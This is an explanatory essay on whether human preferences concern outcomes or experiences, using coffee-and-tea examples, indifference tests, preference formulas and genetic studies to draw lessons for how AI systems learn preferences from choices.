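# Whether a preference is about the outcome or the experience it produces, and why this matters for learning human preferences

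## What a preference ranks, and how machines learn preferences

A preference ranks one option above another. When someone prefers coffee to tea, the object of the preference is the features whose presence or absence makes coffee the better option to that person. Philosophers and economists disagree about what those features are. On the experience reading, a preference is ultimately about what an option feels like to the person who gets it. On the outcome reading, it is at least partly about how things are, whether or not the person ever notices. The disagreement now matters in practice because engineers build AI systems that infer what people want from their choices and then act on those inferences.

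Suppose a guest asks for coffee when the host offers coffee or tea. The guest's preference could be about any of these:

- the liquid, a particular chemical mixture that comes from coffee beans
- its flavour, in which case any other liquid with the same flavour would do as well
- the alertness that follows
- the whole situation of drinking it, with the warm cup, the company and the break from work

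The situation includes both what the guest feels, such as flavour and alertness, and facts about the cup, such as its chemical make-up, which could differ without the guest noticing.

In *We'll give you what you want*, Abdel-Keream, Bessler and colleagues (2023) argue that someone choosing between coffee and tea is choosing between hypothetical episodes of drinking, and that the beverages are only parts of those episodes. They wanted a robot waiter to understand the question "Would you like coffee or tea?" Neither drink exists yet when the host asks, and by convention the question starts a sequence in which the host prepares and serves a drink and the guest drinks it. They add that the two episodes must be alike in other respects, since otherwise a robot could infer that a coffee lover would rather drink coffee in agony than tea while feeling splendid. This account seems right about what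 the options are, but it leaves open which features of an episode make the guest choose it.

### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a **preference** as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, so a person can prefer coffee to tea while disliking both. There is no agreement on what kind of mental state this is. The Encyclopedia of Social Theory's *Preferences* (2006) lists several candidates, including an attitude that causes actions, a tendency to act, and a tendency to feel better on learning that one thing rather than the other is true. Some economists treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in what people choose. That view makes it hard to explain preferences between things nobody can choose between, such as winning one lottery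 prize rather than another. It would also rule out much of the debate about coffee and tea, which depends on imagined drinks that nobody sells.

**Indifference** means ranking two options equally. A person is normally indifferent between two cups of coffee from the same pot. An old puzzle involves 1,000 cups, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who dislikes sugar may well be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference between neighbouring cups comes from the limits of what she can taste, and it doesn't mean she is indifferent to sugar.

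A **utility function** gives each option a number, so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. If only the order matters, coffee at 2 and tea at 1 represent the same preference as coffee at 200 and tea at 1. Decision theorists use lotteries to measure how much more a person likes one option than another. Suppose a person ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, and is indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water. If coffee has a utility of 1 and water has a utility of 0, then tea has a utility of 0.7.

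Economists have used the word "utility" in two senses, which can confuse the question of what a preference ranks. Until around 1900, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mostly took utility to be pleasure, so preferring coffee simply meant getting more pleasure from it. That definition comes close to making every preference about experience. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough, and economists after him took preferences as basic and derived utility numbers from them. In this modern sense, a high utility implies nothing about pleasure, and a coffee drinker can assign a high utility to an outcome she will never feel or hear about.

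An **outcome** is a way the world could turn out, including the parts that the person never observes. Philosophers often represent it as a set of possible worlds, each of which is a complete way for everything to be. "She gets coffee" corresponds to all the worlds in which she gets coffee, regardless of which farm grew the beans. Outcomes can also be much more specific. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* defines an outcome as a proposition that fully describes the world in which someone performs a certain action and a certain state of affairs holds. People don't compare whole worlds when they make everyday choices, and some logicians prefer smaller alternatives that cover only the aspects under consideration.

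An **experience** is what an outcome is like for the person, such as the bitterness and warmth of a cup of coffee and the feeling of waking up. Two outcomes can differ while the experience stays the same. For example, coffee may taste the same whether the beans came from the farm named on the label or from another one.

A preference is **instrumental** when the person holds it because of what the option leads to, and **intrinsic** when she holds it for the option's own sake. A night nurse who dislikes coffee but drinks it to stay awake has an instrumental preference for it, while someone who enjoys the taste has an intrinsic preference for tasting it. Under the experience reading, a preference for the liquid is instrumental, because the person ultimately wants the experience it leads to.

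### From goods to the properties people care about

Economists have faced the same question. They usually describe options as bundles of goods in given quantities. But whether a person would rather have a load of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966, reprinted 1976), Kelvin Lancaster assumed that goods have, or give rise to, several characteristics in fixed proportions, and that people have preferences over those characteristics.

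If each unit of a good supplies fixed amounts of each characteristic, the characteristics a person gets are z = Bx, where x lists the quantities of goods she consumes and B is a table of how much of each characteristic one unit of each good supplies. Her preferences rank different values of z. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cup of coffee supplies 90 milligrams of caffeine and 4 units of bitterness, and a cup of tea supplies 45 milligrams and 1 unit. Two cups of tea then supply as much caffeine as one coffee, with half the bitterness. A person who wants 90 milligrams of caffeine and dislikes bitterness should choose the two teas, even if she has always chosen one cup of coffee over one cup of tea.

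Lancaster's theory fits both readings because it covers both the caffeine in a cup and the alertness the cup produces. It moves the question away from the good itself, but the drawback is that the link from goods to what people get out of them is often very hard to measure.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, turned a similar idea into a general account of preference. They start with a set of options and a set of properties that an option may have or lack. At any time only some of the properties move the person, and they call this set her motivational state, M. She also has a "weighing relation", a ranking of combinations of properties. Her preference between options x and y then follows from the properties that move her:

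x ranks at least as high as y if and only if {properties in M that x has} weighs at least as much as {properties in M that y has}.

Their own example uses cakes that are sweet or healthy, but the same approach works for drinks that differ in roasted flavour and caffeine. Coffee has both properties, decaffeinated coffee has only the flavour, black tea has only the caffeine, and herbal tea has neither. Suppose the person's weighing relation ranks having both properties first, then flavour alone, then caffeine alone, then neither.

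| What moves the person | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| flavour and caffeine | coffee, then decaf, then black tea, then herbal tea |
| flavour only | coffee and decaf equal, above black tea and herbal tea |
| caffeine only | coffee and black tea equal, above decaf and herbal tea |
| neither | all four equal |

A single weighing relation generates all four rankings. Her preferences can change from morning to evening because different properties motivate her, even though she weighs properties the same way throughout.

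Dietrich and List derive this structure from two axioms. The first is that a person is indifferent between two options if they do not differ in any property that motivates her. The second is that if a further property starts to motivate her, her ranking of two options that both lack it does not change. Given a mild condition on which motivational states are possible, these axioms hold exactly when a single weighing relation underlies all her preferences. The first axiom implies that anyone who cares which of two drinks she gets must see some difference between them that motivates her. The indifference test is based on this idea: one varies a single feature and asks whether she still cares which she gets.

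In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) later extended the account so that the properties that motivate a person can include facts about the context of a choice. For example, taking a biscuit can be rude because it is the last one, which is a fact about the context rather than the biscuit itself.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons* (2023), asks what makes it true that one property moves a person and another does not. In his example, you choose coffee over peppermint tea for the taste, but the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup moves you predicts the same choice. Schwarz suggests that one could define the properties that move you as your reasons for the preference, but then the model can no longer explain what it is to have a reason. He also points out that people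 cite reasons of a different sort. For example, you might buy coffee because it will keep you awake in a meeting, but this reason only describes how buying coffee connects to the things you ultimately care about.

The objection seems correct. The framework lets us state precisely each possible answer about what the coffee drinker's preference is about, but we need further evidence to pick the right one. Still, economists and decision theorists routinely ask what a preference for a good is based on, and neither Lancaster nor Dietrich and List came to the question through a special interest in consciousness.

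### How a machine learns preferences

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or statements, so that a machine can act on it. In outline it goes like this:

1. Engineers collect data. They may record what a person does, or show her two options at a time and ask which is better.
2. They fit a reward model to the data. This is a function that takes a description of an option and returns one number, a score for how much people are likely to prefer it.
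3. They train or program a second system to find or produce options with high scores.

Inverse reinforcement learning is one family of methods for learning preferences from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward after its actions and learns to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. For example, a household robot might watch someone walk past the kettle to the coffee machine every morning. It would then look for rewards R(s, a), one for each situation s and action a, whose sum over the morning is higher for that route than for the alternatives.

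Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind many chatbots, usually starts with people comparing responses directly. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. There is no answer key for which poem is better, so developers ask people, fit a reward model to their answers, and train the chatbot to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

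People are not perfectly consistent, so the model has to allow for noise. A common way to do so for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u(A) − u(B))))

P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A when choosing between A and B. u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two options, and exp is the exponential function. The number b, which is zero or greater, measures how closely her choices follow her utilities. If coffee's utility is 1 point higher than tea's, she picks coffee about 73% of the time when b is 1, about 95% of the time when b is 3, and half the time when b is 0.

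The formula is the two-option case of a more general rule, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(b × its expected utility). Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe this rule as the most common model of noisy choice in the field. When A and B are the only options, the probability of choosing A is exp(b·u(A)) divided by the sum of exp(b·u(A)) and exp(b·u(B)), which gives the formula above.

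Learning uses the formula in reverse, to estimate utilities from recorded choices. If the person took coffee on 80 mornings out of 100, the value of b(u(A) − u(B)) that makes this record most probable is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39. With thousands of options, a computer adjusts all the utilities together to make the recorded choices as probable as it can. The choices determine only the product of b and the difference in utilities. Adding 10 to both utilities, or doubling b while halving them, leaves that product unchanged, so a utility of 7 means nothing on its own.

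The formula also leaves open what A stands for, which matters more for the coffee and tea example. A could be a chemical mixture, a flavour or a whole morning. In practice, it is whatever description the engineers give the reward model, such as the name of a drink or the text on a screen. The word "reward" adds to the confusion because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, researchers use it for the intrinsic desirability of a state, for a biological learning signal and for the instrumental value of a step towards a goal. Some work also treats utilities as units of pleasure, which is the old meaning of "utility" and implies that preferences are about experiences.

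The same authors call preference a "thin" concept because it records that one option is better but not why. They argue that a model without the reasons is unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new options in ways she would endorse. Suppose a household robot finds the coffee tin empty. It should offer decaf if its owner drinks coffee for the flavour, but strong black tea if she drinks it for the alertness. Her record of choosing coffee over tea is consistent with either reason.

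### What caused it, what it is about, what is good for the person

Three questions about a preference are easy to confuse: what caused it, what it is about, and whether satisfying it is good for the person. For example, a woman who grew up in a house where everyone drank coffee may come to like it through years of habit. That history caused her preference, but the preference itself may be about the flavour. Coffee may also be bad for her even though she likes it, since it may be ruining her sleep.

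Any of these answers can change while the others stay the same. For example, advertising could have produced the same love of the same flavour. The Encyclopedia of Social Theory reports an objection from moral philosophers that preferences caused by brainwashing or false information should not count in deciding which actions are right. This objection already relies on separating these questions, because it concerns where a preference came from and can apply whatever the preference is about.

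Theories of welfare differ on what is good for a person. Some identify welfare with material conditions, others with getting what one wants, and others with a state of mind such as happiness. On the last view, only experience is good for a person, but this implies nothing about what she prefers. Someone could hold that only happiness is good for people and also grant that they want many other things.

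The gap is clearest when a preference concerns other people. Suppose the drinker wants the farmers who grew her beans to get a fair price. If she never hears what they were paid, it is hard to see how a fair price makes her own life better. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett discusses this as a difficulty for the theory that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it, because many things people desire seem not to affect their own welfare. He suggests distinguishing the object of a desire from the person for whose sake one has it. For example, a parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own.

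This difference matters in practice for a machine that learns from choices. The drinker's choices reflect her concern for the farmers as well as her taste for coffee, so a reward model that fits them well may be a poor guide to her welfare. A system built to make her as well off as possible might save her money by switching to a cheaper brand that tastes identical and pays the farmers less, while one built to satisfy her preferences would keep buying the expensive beans.

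## The coffee and tea argument and the indifference test

Suppose Ana always picks coffee over tea. One argument for the experience reading uses a single imaginary drink to show that her preference was never about coffee as a substance:

1. Ana prefers coffee to tea.
2. If a physically different drink gave her the same flavour and the same mental effects as coffee, she would not care which of the two she got.
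3. If she would not care which of two drinks she got, her preference is not about any of the differences between them.
4. So her preference is not about the physical make-up of the drink.
5. The only things about coffee that she could care about are its physical make-up, its flavour and its mental effects.
6. So her preference is about flavour and mental effects, which are experiences.

The argument needs premises 3 and 5, though a quick version leaves them out. Premise 3 connects what Ana would care about to what her preference is about, and premise 5 rules out everything else she might want from a cup of coffee.

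In "Decision Theory and Folk Psychology" (1991), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people desire an option because of the properties they think it has, which supports premise 3. If Ana wants coffee because it is hot and bitter, she should want any other drink just as much when it is equally hot and bitter and is the same in every other way that matters to her. Dietrich and List's first axiom implies the same thing. But the properties in Pettit's account don't have to be felt. Being a present from a friend is also a property of a cup of coffee, so his account doesn't support premise 5.

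### A drink that nearly exists

Premise 2 is more plausible than it sounds, because the Seattle company Atomo sells coffee made without coffee beans. Axios' *Bean-free "espresso"* (2024) lists millet, guava, date seeds, pea protein and fenugreek among the ingredients, with 100 milligrams of caffeine from green tea in each double shot. According to Global Coffee Report's *Bean-less coffee*, that caffeine is left over from decaffeinating the tea, and Atomo roasts its mixture in a conventional coffee roaster.

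Beanless coffee isn't a perfect match for ordinary coffee. The reviewer in The Takeout's *The Future Of Coffee Is Here, And It's Beanless* thought one canned version came alarmingly close, but found a smoother version less convincing because it lacked bitterness. The cans also had a little less caffeine than the reviewer was used to. If Ana tried the smoother version and went back to ordinary coffee, she might be missing the bitterness, as we would expect if her preference were about the experience. The argument works only if she could not tell the drink from coffee at any point, including an hour later.

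Even a perfect copy could differ from coffee in ways that matter to her. Axios mentions that coffee farming is linked to deforestation and that shipping beans produces carbon emissions, so someone who tasted no difference might still want the beanless drink to protect forests. Atomo also advertises the "ritual" of coffee alongside the taste and aroma. A ritual is not a chemical make-up, a flavour or a mental effect, so premise 5 looks too narrow.

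### The test as a formula

Describe each drink as a pair (p, e), where p is its physical make-up and e is the experience it gives Ana, and let u(p, e) be her utility for it. As far as drinks go, the experience reading holds if

u(p, e) = u(p′, e) for every p and p′, whatever e is.

This means that changing what the drink is made of never changes how much she wants it, as long as the experience stays the same. Her utility must also change with e, because otherwise someone who didn't care about drinks at all would satisfy the equation.

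Ordinary coffee and ordinary tea differ in both p and e. To separate p from e, we need two crossed drinks, a tea-based liquid that tastes and acts like coffee and a coffee-based liquid that tastes and acts like tea. The table gives Ana's utilities if she cares only about experience, if she cares only about make-up, and if she weights experience at 0.8 and make-up at 0.2.

| Drink | Experience only | Make-up only | Mixed |
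|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Tea-based, tastes and acts like coffee | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Coffee-based, tastes and acts like tea | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Tea | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ana cares only about experience, she ranks coffee equal to the tea-based drink that tastes like it, and both above the other two drinks. If she cares only about what a drink is made of, she ranks coffee equal to the coffee-based drink that tastes like tea. In the mixed case, she ranks the four drinks in the order of the table, with no ties. Ordinary coffee scores 1 and ordinary tea scores 0 in all three columns, so a record of her choices on ordinary mornings, however long, can't show which column describes her.

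The mixed case is easy to mistake for indifference. Suppose Ana chooses between coffee and its tea-based copy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with b = 3, she picks coffee 50% of the time if she cares only about experience and about 95% of the time if she cares only about make-up. In the mixed case, the utilities differ by 0.2, and she picks coffee about 65% of the time. Ten choices could not reliably separate 65% from 50%, because chance alone moves the result by about 16 percentage points either way. With a hundred choices, that falls to 5 points, and the difference should show. If her choices were noisier, with b = 1, she would pick coffee 55% of the time in the mixed case, and even a hundred choices might not be enough.

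*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use remembered preferences, includes an example with the same ambiguity. A user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and rules out instant and chain coffee. When the user asks what to order, the benchmark's positive reply recommends an Ethiopian pour-over and its negative reply recommends the house drip coffee. The stored preference describes how the coffee is poured, where the beans come from and who sells it. The user may have found that such coffee tastes better, may value the craft, or both. At an ordinary counter, the pour-over is the right answer whichever reason applies. To find out more, someone would have to offer the user a machine-made cup that tasted exactly the same.

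The ranking doesn't determine the weights either. Suppose Ana cares about make-up only as a tie-breaker. She picks real coffee when two drinks feel the same, but would never give up any of the experience to get it. She then ranks the four drinks as in the mixed case. Lotteries can distinguish the two cases. With weights of 0.8 on experience and 0.2 on make-up, she is indifferent between the tea-based copy for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of coffee and a 20% chance of tea. If make-up only breaks ties, she takes the copy, because the gamble might leave her with the experience of tea.

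The original argument also has a gap here, because it considers only one swap, in which both drinks feel like coffee. Suppose Ana is happy with any drink that either comes from coffee beans or feels like coffee. She gives 1 to the first three drinks in the table and 0 to tea. She passes the test in premise 2, because she likes coffee and its tea-based copy equally. But she prefers the coffee-based drink that feels like tea to actual tea, although the two feel identical. So the equation has to hold for every experience, and a fair trial would use both crossed drinks.

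### When two cups count as different outcomes

The formula treats coffee and its copy as two outcomes that Ana may or may not rank equally. If we instead distinguished outcomes only by the experience they produce, coffee and its copy would be the same outcome, and the experience reading would be true by definition.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome asked how finely to divide outcomes. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem circular. Maurice replies that mountaineering frightens him and sightseeing bores him, but that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. If so, staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and his preferences are not circular. Broome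 worried that anyone could escape any charge of inconsistency this way. He proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them.

This rule is awkward for the coffee test because we would have to decide whether it is rational to care about date seeds in a cup that tastes of coffee before we could ask whether Ana does. It makes more sense to start with fine divisions, count coffee and its copy as different outcomes, and let Ana rank them equally if she wants to. Broome's worry still applies, though. If Ana takes coffee on Monday and the copy on Tuesday, she shouldn't be able to explain this by calling Tuesday's coffee a different outcome from Monday's. The tester should therefore write down in advance which differences are under test.

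### Between the molecules and the experience

Even if Ana doesn't care what molecules are in her cup, it doesn't follow that she cares about experience. A chess player doesn't care whether she plays with wooden pieces, plastic pieces, or on a screen, but she still wants to win, not just to feel that she has won. Winning is a fact about the game that many different arrangements of matter can make true.

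Several accounts of human values put them at this middle level. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that values are concepts that group situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that the person comes to value those concepts and situations for their own sake. On this account, years of pleasant mornings with coffee could lead Ana to value coffee itself. Her concept of coffee would cover espresso, filter coffee and beans from many countries, so she would be indifferent to many chemical differences. The concept might or might not cover a brew of roasted date seeds. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* similarly treats human values as a function of latent variables, which are things in a person's model of the world that she never observes directly.

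Sotala gives an example from American law of an old concept meeting a new case. Landowners traditionally controlled everything above their land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, that rule would have exposed every transcontinental flight to countless lawsuits, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala guesses that the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. Nobody could have reached that judgement knowing only that people wanted ownership to extend upwards, and knowing only that Ana prefers coffee is just as unhelpful once somebody invents a crossed drink.

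A formula from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes it easier to see what a swap can and can't pick out. To capture the fact that someone values a flu vaccination because it prevents flu, he proposes to calculate the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every further outcome x that o affects.

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value that comes from x happening or not if o occurs, minus the same quantity if o doesn't occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coffee experience is worth 1 to Ana and its absence 0. Her probability of getting the experience is 0.9 if she drinks coffee and 0.1 if she doesn't, so the impact of the coffee is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If she doesn't care about the liquid for its own sake, r is 0 and coffee is worth 0.8 to her, as is any copy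 that is equally likely to produce the experience.

So if Ana values coffee and the copy differently, the difference comes either from r or from some effect other than the experience, such as forests or farmers' wages. If she values them equally, the simplest explanation is that r is the same for both drinks and no other effect matters, but the terms could also cancel out. For example, she might give real coffee an extra 0.1 for its own sake and the copy an extra 0.1 for its benefit to forests. She would then be indifferent between the two cups even though she cares about both differences.

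### Felt flavour and flavour as a property of the drink

"Flavour" can mean the taste Ana experiences or the drink's power to produce that taste in people who drink it. The two usually go together, but a pill that acts on Ana's tongue could separate them by making tea taste like coffee to her for an hour. The tea hasn't changed, and it still tastes like tea to everyone else. Miracle fruit, a real berry, does something similar by making sour food taste sweet.

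If Ana only wants the felt taste, she should be as happy with tea and a pill as with coffee, assuming that both have the same later effects and that the pill costs nothing and is no bother to take. If she'd rather have a drink that itself has the flavour, her preference is partly about the drink. Some people probably would prefer this, such as a cook who wants the soup itself to taste good and wouldn't be satisfied with changing how the guests taste it. The word "flavour" in Premise 2 could mean either the felt taste or a property of the drink, and the conclusion follows only if it means the felt taste.

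*How Do We Differ When We Differ in Taste?* uses olives to separate the same two things. Adrie eats a hundred olives, and the last ones disgust her a little. She can truthfully say that they taste the same as before, although eating them no longer feels the same. Beiro loses the ability to detect salt partway through his hundred olives, though they are as salty as ever. The paper concludes that how food tastes to someone depends on which of its qualities the person detects, and not only on what eating it feels like overall.

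The same paper also raises the question of whether people like their own experiences at all. It assumes that Adrie likes both eating olives and the experience of eating them, but it reports the philosopher Ben Bramble's objection that this gives her one attitude too many, since ordinary people may like only the activity. The crossed drinks can't settle this because Ana still drinks from a cup in every case, even when the liquid changes. She could pass the test because she likes drinking things that taste of coffee. Removing the activity as well would require something like Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that produces any experience while the user floats in a tank.

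### Feeling alert and being alert

The same problem affects "mental effects", and here it probably matters more. Coffee makes people feel awake, and it also helps them notice things and react. Imagine one drink that makes Ana feel wide awake but leaves her reactions slow, and another that restores her reactions but leaves her feeling drowsy. She would be foolish to choose the first before a long drive home at night. The night nurse who drinks coffee to stay awake presumably wants to read doses correctly, and feeling alert without being alert would endanger her patients.

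Premise 2 can be read in two ways. If "the same mental effects" includes actually being alert, the premise is plausible, but the argument shows only that Ana cares about flavour and alertness, and being alert is a fact about what she can do. If the phrase covers only feelings, the premise supports the intended conclusion but is false for anyone who drinks coffee to function. The argument seems convincing partly because readers can easily accept the premise in the first sense and then draw the conclusion that follows from the second.

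A defender could reply that Ana cares about being alert only because a crash would hurt. That reply extends e from the moment of drinking to everything Ana will ever feel. This repair is sensible, but it makes the test much harder to run, because two drinks would have to give her the same experiences for the rest of her life. It also works less well for the nurse, who may never find out that she gave the wrong dose.

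### Experiences are physical too, on many views

On many views in the philosophy of mind, an experience is a physical process in the brain or depends completely on one. If so, when Ana prefers the taste of coffee, she prefers one arrangement of matter in her brain to another. These views therefore rule out the stronger conclusion people sometimes draw, that her preference isn't about an arrangement of matter at all.

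The argument can avoid this by contrasting two places, the cup and the brain. This is clear enough, but it makes the conclusion sound less striking. It also limits what p can stand for in the formula. If p described all the matter in the world, including Ana's brain, then on these views p would determine e, and we couldn't freely change p while keeping e the same. So p has to leave out whatever in her brain produces the experience.

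Alternatively, the argument can contrast two levels of description. Ana cares about her brain process as a bitter taste, not as a pattern of firing neurons. But the cup also has higher-level descriptions, such as "coffee" or "what my host made for me". If a surgeon replaced a few of Ana's neurons with devices that did the same job, and everything tasted as before, she might well not care. That would show only that she doesn't care which parts produce the taste, not that she doesn't care about the taste. Similarly, her indifference to the cup's molecules doesn't show that she is indifferent to whether it holds coffee.

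### Running the test fairly

Ana has to know about the swap when she gives her ranking. If the host secretly serves her the copy and she doesn't complain, this shows only that she can't tell the difference. She wouldn't complain about a secret swap even if she would strongly object to it once she knew.

But she mustn't know about it while she drinks. If she learns halfway through that the cup contains date seeds, she may feel slight disgust, as Adrie did at her hundredth olive. That changes her experience even though the flavour is the same, so if she then asks for real coffee, the experience reading explains why. The same problem arises in experiments on labels and origins. The solution is to describe both futures to her beforehand, explain that she won't know or wonder which drink she has been given, and ask which future she would choose.

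The tester also has to specify whether "the same experience" includes enjoyment. Chris Heathwood thinks that a sensation is a pleasure because the person wants that very sensation, for its own sake, while having it, so two people can have exactly the same sensation and only one of them enjoy it. *How Do We Differ When We Differ in Taste?* discusses his view and defends the opposing claim that ordinary differences in taste always involve some difference in what the experience is like. If Heathwood is right, the tester has to match Ana's enjoyment of the two cups separately from the sensations.

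The drinks also need to be equal in price and in their effects on sleep, health and other people, or the tester needs to count these differences as part of what is being tested. Otherwise a preference for one drink might only be a preference for sleeping well, and apparent indifference might come from two concerns that cancel out.

Finally, people can be wrong about what they would want. A commenter on *One step hypotheticals*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, asks whether such questions reveal a hidden preference or force a choice that the person later sticks to for consistency. A forced choice seems a real risk with crossed drinks, which most people have never thought about. Two partial checks are to reword the question on another day and to add a small bonus to one drink. If Ana is indifferent between coffee and its copy, adding ten pence to one should be enough to make her choose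 it. If she still can't choose, she may have no settled ranking of the two, which is different from ranking them equally.

Watching what Ana chooses doesn't remove the problem. *Heavy coffee drinkers want coffee a lot more than they actually like* (Young, 2020) reports a study suggesting that heavy coffee drinkers drink it mostly or entirely out of addiction, not for pleasure. If Ana is one of them, her choices may follow a craving. Sotala describes an experiment in which children could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and knew they would get the treats on the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five, but it would be silly to conclude that they preferred two treats.

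### What a pass and a failure establish

Suppose Ana passes the test. She knows what is in both cups, every other effect is equal, and she is still indifferent between coffee and its tea-based copy. This is good evidence that she doesn't want that particular liquid for its own sake, at least when she can have the coffee experience anyway. But it doesn't show whether she values, for their own sake, things the two cups have in common, such as her being alert or her host having made her a drink. For the experience reading to be true of her taste in drinks, she would have to pass for every difference she can't feel, whichever experience the drinks produce, and no list of drinks could cover every case. Passing is stronger evidence for some differences than for others. For example, her not caring who grew the beans is stronger evidence than her not caring about a few molecules.

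Passing the indifference test is still useful to a machine. Abdel-Keream and colleagues want their robot to work out which preferences it can satisfy with what is in the kitchen, such as when the sugar has run out but there are other sweeteners. If the guest has passed the test for sugar and sweetener, the robot can offer the sweetener without knowing whether the guest ultimately cares about tasting sweetness or about having a sweet drink. But it can't assume that the guest would accept a pill that made unsweetened tea taste sweet.

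If a preference for coffee passes the indifference test, that also doesn't show that other preferences would. Coffee is an easy case for the view that preferences are about experiences, since taste and alertness are the obvious reasons to drink it. *How Do We Differ When We Differ in Taste?* sets aside a taste for collecting old photographs, because the collector's attitude to the experience of looking at the photographs probably doesn't explain that taste.

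One pair of drinks is enough to fail the test. If Ana meets all the conditions and still wants the real coffee, then u(p, e) and u(p′, e) differ for that pair, and her preference is at least partly about something she will never experience. She may still care mostly about flavour, as in the mixed case, where experience has four-fifths of the weight. The failure also doesn't show what else she cares about. It could be the beans, the people who grew them or simply the fact that it is coffee. Finding out would take further swaps that change one of these at a time.

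## What experiments with drinks, labels and duplicates show

Several experiments come close to offering people Ana's choice. Researchers have served the same drink under different labels and offered children exact copies of the toys they sleep with. Two large genetic studies also provide evidence on whether people drink coffee for its flavour or its caffeine, a distinction missing from the coffee and tea argument.

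### Flavour or caffeine

Coffee is bitter, and people dislike bitterness from birth, probably because many poisons are bitter. We might therefore expect people who taste bitterness more strongly to drink less coffee. *Understanding the role of bitter taste perception in coffee, tea and alcohol* (Ong, Hwang and colleagues, 2018) tested this using the genes and drinking habits of 438,870 people in the UK Biobank health study.

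The team used Mendelian randomisation. Chance determines which variants of a gene a child inherits from its parents, so comparing people with different variants is a bit like running a randomised trial. The team picked three variants, each of which makes one substance taste more bitter: caffeine, quinine (the bitter ingredient in tonic water) or a synthetic chemical known as PROP.

A separate study of 1,757 young Australian twins and their siblings supplied the effect of each variant on taste. Each copy of the caffeine variant raised a person's bitterness rating by 0.264 standard deviations, a unit for how widely ratings vary between people. In UK Biobank, each copy went with about 0.039 more cups of coffee a day. Dividing 0.039 by 0.264 gives about 0.15 extra cups a day for each standard deviation of bitterness. The published estimates for all three substances are:

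| Substance that tastes more bitter | Change in cups of coffee a day |
|---|---|
| Caffeine | +0.146 |
| Quinine | −0.081 |
| PROP | −0.021 |

People who find caffeine more bitter drink more coffee. The effect is small, about one extra cup a week for people who average two cups a day. Ong and colleagues suggest that drinkers may learn to like the taste of caffeine because of the stimulation that follows. For tea, all three effects ran the other way, possibly because people in UK Biobank who drink more coffee tend to drink less tea. The study used only one genetic variant for each substance, so it can't rule out that a variant affects coffee drinking through something other than taste.

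Cornelis and van Dam (2021), in *Genetic determinants of liking and intake of coffee and other bitter foods*, also looked at how people take their coffee. Milk and sugar hide bitterness, so the researchers expected genes for bitter taste to matter most for black coffee. They expected genes for the body's response to caffeine to matter equally however the coffee was prepared. Up to 126,599 people in UK Biobank had rated how much they liked coffee or tea with and without sugar, and up to 86,006 had recorded what they drank. Up to 6,187 more participants came from two American studies of nurses and other health professionals.

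Variants near AHR and CYP1A2, two genes that affect how the body breaks down caffeine, were associated with drinking more coffee, especially caffeinated coffee. They were also associated with liking coffee more, and this link was stronger for coffee without sugar, even though neither gene has a known role in taste. A variant of another gene, ADORA2A, is linked to feeling anxious after caffeine. People with this variant liked coffee slightly less, and in the American data each copy raised the odds of avoiding coffee because of its bitterness by about 13%. This suggests that caffeine's effects put these people off coffee, although they blamed the taste.

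Cornelis and van Dam think people come to associate the bitterness of coffee with caffeine's effects on them, and then like or dislike the taste accordingly. Dark chocolate fits this explanation. It contains a little caffeine, and several of the caffeine-related gene variants were associated with liking it, but none were associated with liking bitter foods in general. Bitter taste genes may still matter for some people, since *Association Analysis of Bitter Receptor Genes in Five Isolated Populations* reports a link between variants of one such gene, TAS2R43, and liking coffee.

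If this is right, Ana could truthfully say that she drinks coffee for the taste, but still like the taste only because of years of caffeine.

### Why genes bear on causes more than objects

Genetic studies compare people with different genes, so they help explain why one person came to like coffee more than another. To find out what Ana's preference is about, though, we need to know which differences between drinks she would care about now.

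Suppose Ana's body breaks down caffeine quickly, so she can drink a lot of coffee without feeling anxious. After ten years she may drink it for the flavour, for the alertness or because she has grown fond of the café that serves it. Her genes and the number of cups she drinks are consistent with any of these reasons, so we could learn more about why she drinks coffee by offering her decaf than by sequencing her DNA.

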